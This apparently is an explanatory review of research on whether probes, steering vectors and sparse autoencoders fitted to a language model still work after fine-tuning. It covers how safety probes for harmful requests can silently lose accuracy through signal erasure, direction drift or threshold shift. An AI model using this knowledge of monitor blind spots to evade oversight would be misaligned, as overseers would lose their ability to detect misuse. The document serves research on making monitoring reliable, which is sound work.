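# Do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders still work after a model is fine-tuned?

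## What are these tools, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are tools for studying or changing what happens inside a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, to predict the next word. A probe uses the numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector changes the numbers to alter the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the numbers into parts that a person can try to interpret.

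Researchers fit each tool to one particular set of weights, the parameters that training adjusts. When developers train the model further, to make it a chat assistant, a reasoning model or something more specialized, the weights change but the tool does not. Companies already rely on such tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that informed the probes now used to protect the public versions of Gemini against misuse for cyberattacks.

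### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a so-called MLP part, a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this for the vector x at layer l as

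x̃ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn(x⁽ˡ⁾), then x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x̃ + MLP(x̃),

where the attention term also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out. An activation, as the word is used here, is the value of that total at one layer and one token position. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters it is typically a vector of about 4,000 numbers.

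All three tools treat an activation as a point in a high-dimensional space. They rest on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in this space, so that moving along a direction means more or less of the concept.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe gives each activation x a score,

s = w·x + b,

and flags the input if s reaches a threshold T. Here w is a vector of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. To fit them, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and lets logistic regression find the w and b that best predict the labels. Only the part of x that lies along w affects the score, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing it.

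A working probe needs more than w and b. Someone also has to choose the layer and the tokens it reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight. Many probes also rescale each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation on the fitting data. All of this stays fixed when the probe is frozen, including the means and standard deviations, which describe the old model's activations. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

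A steering vector most often comes from a subtraction. The researcher takes prompts with some feature and prompts without it, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

r = μ₊ − μ₋.

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes this difference of means as the most established method. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction for refusal. There are two ways to use the result. One can add it, x′ = x + αr, where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push. Or one can project it out: with r̂ for r rescaled to length one,

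x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂,

which leaves an activation with no component along r̂ at all. Addition usually happens at a single layer. Removal has to happen at every layer, since later layers can otherwise write the component back, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) for that reason projects its direction out at all 80 layers of the model it examines.

An SAE needs no labels. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, and in its simplest form it computes

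f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary holds n directions d₁ to dₙ, many more than the activation has coordinates, and the code f gives the amount of each. Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the size of f. The penalty drives most values in f to zero; other versions instead keep only the k largest values. Each activation thus becomes a sum of a few dictionary entries, called latents, and researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is active. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, giving each latent one direction per model.

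### How a successor comes about

Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, which continues documents and does little else reliably. Post-training makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, a program can score an answer by checking whether the result is correct.

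*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of the open model OLMo 3 and uses 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 150,000 preference pairs. The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 with reinforcement learning last, Apertus 1.5 with reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of OLMo 3 with reinforcement learning directly on the base model.

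Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger model. Tsatsos notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way, using 800,000 samples that it curated with its large model R1, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to carry out such training. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

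W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where r is the rank of the change and α a scaling constant (unrelated to the steering vector and its coefficient). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million in W, less than 1%. A developer can keep BA as a separate adapter or merge it into W for good.

### What transfer means

In Duan's definition of transfer, φ(x) is the activation that the earlier model computes for an input x, and φ′(x) is its successor's activation at the same layer. A researcher fits a probe h on φ(x), freezes it, and tests whether h(φ′(x)) is still accurate. The same definition applies to a steering vector or an SAE. It requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) had to exclude the step from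 Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the length of the activation vector changed.

A tool's score on the successor means little without two others to compare it with: its score on the earlier model, and the score of a refit tool, which is the same kind of tool fitted anew on the successor. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the base model and 0.80 on the chat model. If a refit probe scores 0.90 on the chat model, the old probe is out of date. If the refit probe also scores 0.80, the chat model's activations at that layer are harder to classify, and replacing the probe will not help. It is easier to miss a problem when the old probe still scores 0.90 on the chat model but a refit one would score 0.96.

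Comparing base and chat models is harder because chat models expect a template around each message, with markers for who is speaking, and base models do not. Tsatsos feeds raw text to all models so that the tokens are identical, but this puts the chat models outside their normal format. If the chat models received the template instead, both the input and the weights would differ between the models, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

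A tool fitted to one model should not be expected to work on another from a separate training run. Elhage and colleagues observe that the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing what the model does. For any rotation Q, we can change every matrix that writes x to the stream so that it writes Qx, and every matrix that reads from the stream so that it first undoes Q. The outputs stay the same for every text. But a probe with weights w, fitted before the change, now computes w·Qx instead of w·x, and if Q is a random rotation in 4,000 dimensions, the two numbers are almost unrelated. Nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same rotation. An Anthropic note, *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, reports that single coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to the way the Adam optimiser scales its updates. The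 probe still should not transfer, because nothing makes the same coordinate stand for the same thing in both models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) therefore moves probes between unrelated models by describing each activation by its angles to a shared set of example inputs instead of its raw coordinates.

A successor is different because its training starts from the earlier model's weights. Before that training begins, its activations are identical to the earlier model's. Shire and Kim checked this for their untrained LoRA adapters and found bit-for-bit agreement at every layer they examined. The activations then drift in small steps during training. The usual training objective rewards good answers but doesn't constrain which directions carry the information, so the shared starting point makes reuse plausible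 but doesn't guarantee it.

Transfer would also save a lot of work. According to Bakker and Louizos, building a probe for a new model may require collecting labelled activations, selecting a layer, and fitting and validating the probe. Tsatsos says a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for a first version, but demanding uses need far more, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses up to a million labels. With SAEs, the work is mainly computation. An SAE with 65,536 latents for a model of width 4,096 has over 500 million parameters, and each layer of interest needs its own SAE, trained on activations from a very large number of tokens.

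### The measures

Most studies of probes report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

A probe in use also needs a threshold, T, and two rates describe how it performs at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Operators usually choose the false-positive rate in advance and set T to match. For a rate of 1% on 1,000 harmless prompts, they set T near the tenth-highest score.

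For an SAE, the unexplained variance is the sum of |x − x̂|² over many activations, divided by the sum of their squared distances from their mean. Zero is a perfect reconstruction. A value of 1 is no better than returning the mean every time, and a badly outdated SAE can do worse than that. The measure weighs all directions by how much the activations vary along them, whether or not the model makes use of them. Cross-entropy loss recovered is meant to correct for this. Cross-entropy is the model's error in predicting the next token, and the procedure is to replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and see how much the error grows:

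loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the normal loss, L_SAE the loss with reconstructions, and L₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.1 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 99%. That sounds close to perfect, but only because wiping out a layer is so destructive. An increase of 0.1 in the loss of a language model is not small.

The cosine between two directions, u·v / (|u||v|), is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions two random directions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.5 indicates a strong relation. Two cautions apply. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate the result; in one model family, Tsatsos got unscaled cosines anywhere from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts went in, and so rescales the coordinates first. The other caution concerns sampling.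 Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows that two estimates of the very same difference of means, from separate halves of the data, have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where n is the number of prompts per class, d the width of the model, and ρ the distance between the class means in units of the spread along one coordinate. On a small Qwen model with 256 prompts per class this came to between 0.978 and 0.994. A cosine of 0.98 between the old direction and the new one may therefore reflect no change at all.

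### Three ways to fail

Suppose a toy model has activations with only two coordinates. Harmless prompts form a cloud centred on (0, 0) and harmful ones a cloud centred on (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is just the first coordinate, and T = 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The model is then fine-tuned while the probe stays frozen.

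| What fine-tuning did | Harmless centre | Harmful centre | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refit probe | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Information gone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| Direction moved | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1% | 1% |
| Scores shifted up | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
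| Scores shifted down | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

*The flagged shares are those of the frozen probe at its old threshold.*

If the information is gone (what Duan calls signal erasure), the clouds overlap completely and no probe at this layer can separate them. If the direction has moved (representational drift), the clouds are as far apart as before, but along the second coordinate, which the frozen probe ignores. The frozen probe gives the same numbers in both cases, and only the refit probe can distinguish them.

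A right angle is an extreme case. Tsatsos derives that, for round clouds like these, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the original separation after a turn by an angle θ, so a turn of 30° leaves 87% of it. In the example, the AUC then falls only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97, but the detection rate falls from 75% to 61%.

When the scores of both classes shift by the same amount along the direction w, w still separates the classes and the AUC does not change, but the threshold T is now in the wrong place. Moving T by the same amount fully corrects the problem. In artificial data that Varshney built to demonstrate this, the AUC stayed the same while accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% where the signal itself had weakened, so it helps to know which failure has occurred. The shift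 also occurs in real training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning moved harmful cases across a frozen probe's boundary while the two classes stayed separable.

The same distinctions apply roughly to the other tools. A steering vector has a length instead of a threshold, and if a successor's activations have grown, a vector of the same length may be too weak even if its direction is still right. In an SAE, the encoder's constants bₑ act like thousands of separate thresholds, so a general shift in the activations can turn on latents that should be inactive.

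None of these failures raises an error. The formula w·x + b returns a number for any vector of the right length, and logistic regression computes its confidence only from the vector's distance from the boundary. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial noise to the vectors that a frozen toxicity classifier receives. Accuracy fell to 52%, about that of a coin toss, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Artificial noise is a poor guide to how often real fine-tuning does such damage, but the classifier computes confidence the same way in both cases. The number of requests the probe flags is not much more informative. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then when the direction moves in the example above, the share of harmful requests the probe catches falls from three quarters to almost none, while the share of all traffic it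 flags falls only from 1.07% to 1.00%.

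## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

A frozen tool can work on a successor only if fine-tuning leaves the part of the activations it uses unchanged. Early studies suggested that it mostly does. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks. In Tsatsos's summary, they found that fine-tuning adds a thin layer on top of a model's existing capabilities rather than rebuilding them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues compared how a base model and its fine-tuned version track entities, such as which object is in the red box after reading a list of boxes and their contents. The same components did the same job in both models, but more strongly after fine-tuning.

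Zhou and colleagues proposed a broader idea in 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe will still work. A researcher may recognise the same mechanism in two models even if the activations have rotated by a large angle, but a frozen probe keeps its old weights and could fail after such a rotation. Tsatsos also considers distillation a heavier intervention than the fine-tuning in either study. So it matters how much, and where, each kind of training changes the model.

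### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after a stage of post-training, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread thinly over nearly all layers and matrices. They were also close to full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions as a LoRA update is.

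How many weights change seems to depend less on the kind of training than on the text used. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left less than 10% unchanged. They argue that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. A KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from their starting values, made almost no difference (69.8% of weights unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

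*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar counts for other models, but the pattern is less consistent. One supervised run left 60% of the weights unchanged, while one reinforcement learning run left only 47%. Distillation from R1 left the smallest share unchanged, under 3%.

| Model after training | Training | Text close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged | Counted by |
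|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | no | 2.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | no | 7.7% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO, after supervised fine-tuning | yes | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | supervised, on its own sampled answers | yes | 91.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | yes | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
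| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | reinforcement learning | yes | 46.5% | Wu and colleagues |

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change is lost unless it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 therefore has to move by about 0.00004. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put a typical reinforcement learning step at around 0.000003, so this weight would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. They found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% have the same bfloat16 value after it. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training runs entirely in 32-bit precision.

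*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues instead that rounding makes the weight changes look sparser but does not cause the underlying pattern. It reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer of the principal weights, those that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, than chance would predict.

Longer training changes more weights. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell slowly and levelled off at around 80%. Wu and colleagues also saw this share fall during training in models with one and four billion parameters. But 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, so the length of training alone doesn't determine how many weights change.

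These counts of changed weights are only indirect evidence of whether a frozen tool still works, so one has to look at the activations. Changing one weight in every row of a matrix is enough to change every number in its output, and a change to every weight can be too small to matter.

### How far the activations move

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared the activations of fine-tuned models and their bases on identical prompts. For distilled models, the mean cosine with the base ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. If the two vectors are equally long, the difference between them is 28% to 65% as long as either vector. For checkpoints trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine was at least 0.9998 and the measured difference was 0.6% to 1.8%. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change,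 and warns that they are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

In these models, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 30° to 35° during distillation. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

Later studies mostly also find that reinforcement learning moves activations little. *PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after this training and reports a centred kernel alignment (CKA) above 0.998 at every layer. Behaviour changed a great deal in the same experiments, with a 24-billion-parameter model gaining 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and is 1 if the arrangements are identical. But it ignores rotations, and a rotation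 can break a frozen probe. A high CKA is therefore reassuring only together with evidence that the directions themselves have not moved, such as Tsatsos's cosines.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one frozen SAE throughout a training run and found more change. The SAE always describes an activation with 32 active latents. By the end of training, the overlap with the base model's active latents (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) had fallen to 0.716, equivalent to sharing about 27 of the 32. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. The largest change in any latent was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6. The turnover probably looks larger than the change behind it, because an SAE that always keeps 32 latents may swap one for another after a very small change, and this one missed half of the variance from the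 start, but it would still be too strong to say that almost nothing changes.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of training methods in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then tested refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and other behaviour that neither task was meant to affect. Supervised fine-tuning changed the test results by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Inside the models, supervised fine-tuning weakened the separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, while reinforcement learning preserved it.

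At its strongest setting, a KL penalty roughly halved the drift in behaviour from supervised fine-tuning here. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' findings, because they counted how many weights changed during reinforcement learning, not how far the model moved.

In some of the supervised runs, a behaviour such as sycophancy first got worse and then partly recovered, but the activations kept moving further from the original model's with each checkpoint. A probe or other tool built for the original model may therefore be inaccurate on its successor, even if the two models behave alike.

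### What a model represents and what it uses

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam, compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions to test whether post-training changes the model's representation or its readout. A refit probe can measure what the model represents, and the readout is how the model turns that representation into an answer.

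The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The prompt gave the text and then asked the question, and Laubrock recorded how much more likely the model found the answer "AI" than "human". Probes and answers both give each text a score, so the same measure works for both:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in units of that width. Zero is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and 2 to an AUC of 0.92. A negative value means that the scores run the wrong way, with human texts looking more like AI than AI texts do.

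Refit probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was mostly near zero and often below it. Post-training lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. That average stayed fairly similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but individual results varied, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings. The information the probes used was superficial, since classifiers that only count words did as well.

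Three of the base models have published checkpoints for each stage of post-training, and in most cases the drop came with supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and stayed there through reinforcement learning and DPO. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and then barely changed. But in one line of OLMo 3, the decline on the chat messages came only with DPO.

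Post-training can also improve a readout. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Refit probes were perfect in all six base models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the d′ of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. OLMo 2's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly.

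### Where in the prompt and the network the change sits

Laubrock then fitted probes on each base model and tested them on its successor, and vice versa. On the tokens of the text, these probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth, compared with probes refitted on the model being tested. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network. For a probe with a d′ of 2.5, a loss of 1 would lower the AUC from 0.96 to 0.86.

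This is partly because attention draws only on earlier tokens. The model processes the text before it reaches the question, so any change post-training makes to how it answers that question has to appear at tokens after the text.

The good result at the text tokens is weaker than it looks, because most probes scored so close to the maximum on the longer texts that a moderate loss could not show. The chat messages are a better test, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations using that model's own mean and spread, so the test shows that the direction survived but cannot detect a shift in the scores.

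Changes in direction explain only part of the loss at the last token. In four of the six families, even probes refit at that token did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training, so some information had become harder to read.

Gemma 3 changed the most. In the three families with published stages, CKA at the text tokens was between 0.97 and 0.999. In the two Gemma 3 models, the median was about 0.8 at the text tokens and between 0.2 and 0.3 at the last token. On the newspaper segments, the transferred probe for the smaller Gemma model performed close to chance at the last token. Probes at the text tokens still worked after transfer in Gemma, so most of the change at those tokens apparently didn't affect the direction the probes use.

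To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching. This works without any adjustment because both checkpoints started from the same weights. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the supervised fine-tuned one, d′ on the textbook summaries was +0.59, slightly better than the base model. When the first 8 came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. So a decline in the final answer can originate in the weights of early layers. However, the second hybrid did worse than either of the models it came from, and Laubrock cautions that stitching itself has side effects.

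Activation patching is more selective. It runs one checkpoint but replaces its activations at chosen tokens, after one layer, with the other checkpoint's activations for the same prompt. At layer 16, halfway through the network, swapping activations at the text tokens had almost no effect on the authorship judgments. Swapping them at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole difference between the base and fine-tuned models, in both directions.

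The division is less clear in the lower layers of Apertus. When Laubrock moved activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the text tokens accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12 and none of it from layer 14 upwards. In OLMo 2, the text tokens had no effect on the authorship judgments at any layer.

For the negated statements, by contrast, the representation of the text changed most in OLMo 2. Putting the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The highest share was 45% in the larger Gemma 3 model, 23% in Apertus and 19% in the smaller Gemma. Post-training can therefore change the representation as well as the readout. In all these cases, however, the difference had reached the tokens after the text by about the middle of the network.

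In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added only about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The model's answers on the newspaper segments had a d′ of −0.06 after training on the conversations alone and 2.18 when correctly labelled judgments were added. Probes at the text tokens still transferred almost without loss. At the last token, in the upper third of the network, the transfer loss was 0.22 with the conversations alone and 2.09 with the correct labels added. With random labels, the loss was 0.86 even though the d′ of the answers stayed at −0.06, so again a probe transferred less well without a corresponding change in the model's answers.

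### What to expect for each tool

These results suggest that a probe will transfer best if it detects a property of the text and reads the tokens of that text, preferably in the middle of the network. The Tsatsos probes meet the first two conditions, because they read the last eight tokens of an unformatted request, which are all part of the request. A probe on the last token, as in Duan's study, is less likely to transfer if a question or chat-template markers follow the request. Probes that predict what the model is about to do, such as whether it will refuse, should be even less likely to transfer, since they depend on the part of the computation that post-training is meant to change.

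Fine-tuning can also change the meaning of a direction, so a label such as "truth direction" may stand for different things in a base model and its fine-tuned version. Laubrock fitted a probe on simple true and false statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus), apparently because it responded to whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe refitted in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

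A steering vector depends on the readout even more than a probe does, because it affects the output only through what later layers do with it. Laubrock shifted OLMo 2's activations at the answer position by two standard deviations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. The shift changed the log-odds of the answer by 0.09 in the base model, no more than random directions did, and by 1.07 after supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock re-estimated the direction for each checkpoint and treats the result as a consistency check, not independent evidence. But it illustrates why a high cosine similarity between an old and a new steering vector would not guarantee the same effect.

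An SAE's unexplained variance, averaged over all tokens, can stay low even if its reconstruction is poor at the few tokens where the model prepares its answer, because tokens of ordinary text far outnumber them. Similarly, a latent's label may still seem to fit after fine-tuning because the latent is active on the same texts, even though its influence on the answer has changed.

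## Do probes still separate the cases they were trained to separate?

Probes for harmful requests usually still work after fine-tuning. Results for other properties are more mixed, and two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and used them on reasoning and chat models with almost no loss. Duan found that small LoRA fine-tunes made about half of the probes in a large benchmark noticeably worse. Both studies measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the difference.

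### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos used four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors, one that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and one that the base model's developer turned into a chat model, for a total of eight transfers.

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both kinds, as in the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. Each test used seven groups to choose the layer and fit the probe, and the eighth to score it, so the probe was always scored on kinds of prompts that were absent from its training data. Tsatsos then applied the frozen probe to the successor.

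| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on the base model | AUC on the successor, frozen | AUC on the successor, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
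| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, but 450 prompts are too few to rule out a loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. The agreement between the eight transfers is better evidence than any single transfer.

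In all eight cases, a probe refitted on the successor scored higher than the base model's probe had scored on the base model. The frozen probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the refit ones, so a frozen probe can keep its AUC after post-training and still do worse than a refit one. Post-training seems to make some properties easier for probes to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters and for every number of training labels.

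The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and the rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUC. Sampling noise explains little of the rotation, since correcting for noise changed the cosines of these angles by at most 0.03 for the distilled models.

Distillation turned unrelated directions about as far as the safety direction. Tsatsos showed this with 38 control directions. Thirty-five came from the 35 ways to divide eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three came from surface features: "How" as the opening word, a capitalised word later in the prompt, and above-median length. In three model families, distillation turned the safety direction slightly further than any of the 35 split directions, and in the fourth slightly less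 far than all of them. The length direction turned further than the safety direction in every family.

### Why a rotation of 30° costs so little

The rule from the first section, that a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that in the successor, the scores of safe and unsafe prompts come from two round Gaussian clouds with spread σ in every direction, whose centres lie a distance d′σ apart. The best probe measures position along the line between the centres. Now draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean d′σ and spread √2·σ, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

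AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The frozen probe measures position along a different line, at an angle θ to the best one. Seen along that line, the centres are only d′σ·cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe thus keeps a share cos θ of the separation, and

AUC(frozen) = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC(refit))).

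A refit AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of 1.99, since Φ⁻¹(0.92) is 1.405. A rotation of 30° multiplies d′ by cos 30° = 0.866, which leaves 1.72. The AUC is then Φ(1.217), or about 0.89, a loss of 0.03. The same probe would score 0.91 at 17° and 0.76 at 60°. A probe can tolerate a rotation that looks large because cosines fall slowly at small angles.

The probes on the distilled models kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. Tsatsos suggests this is because part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

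This is possible because real clouds are not round. Suppose the spread is 1 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second, and the base model's class centres are at (0, 0) and (3, 0). Fine-tuning then moves the second centre to (3, 1.73), which turns the line between the centres by 30°. The frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, so its separation is still 3. The best refit probe reaches only 3.06, because the second coordinate is too noisy for the new difference along it to add much. The frozen probe therefore keeps 98% of the available separation, whereas the formula for round clouds gives 87%.

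Another possible reason is that a refit probe learns several thousand weights from only about 400 prompts, so it misses the best direction too, and the frozen probe looks better by comparison. The evidence for the pattern is thin. It comes from four distilled models, with a p-value of 0.035, and the chat models show no consistent difference from the formula.

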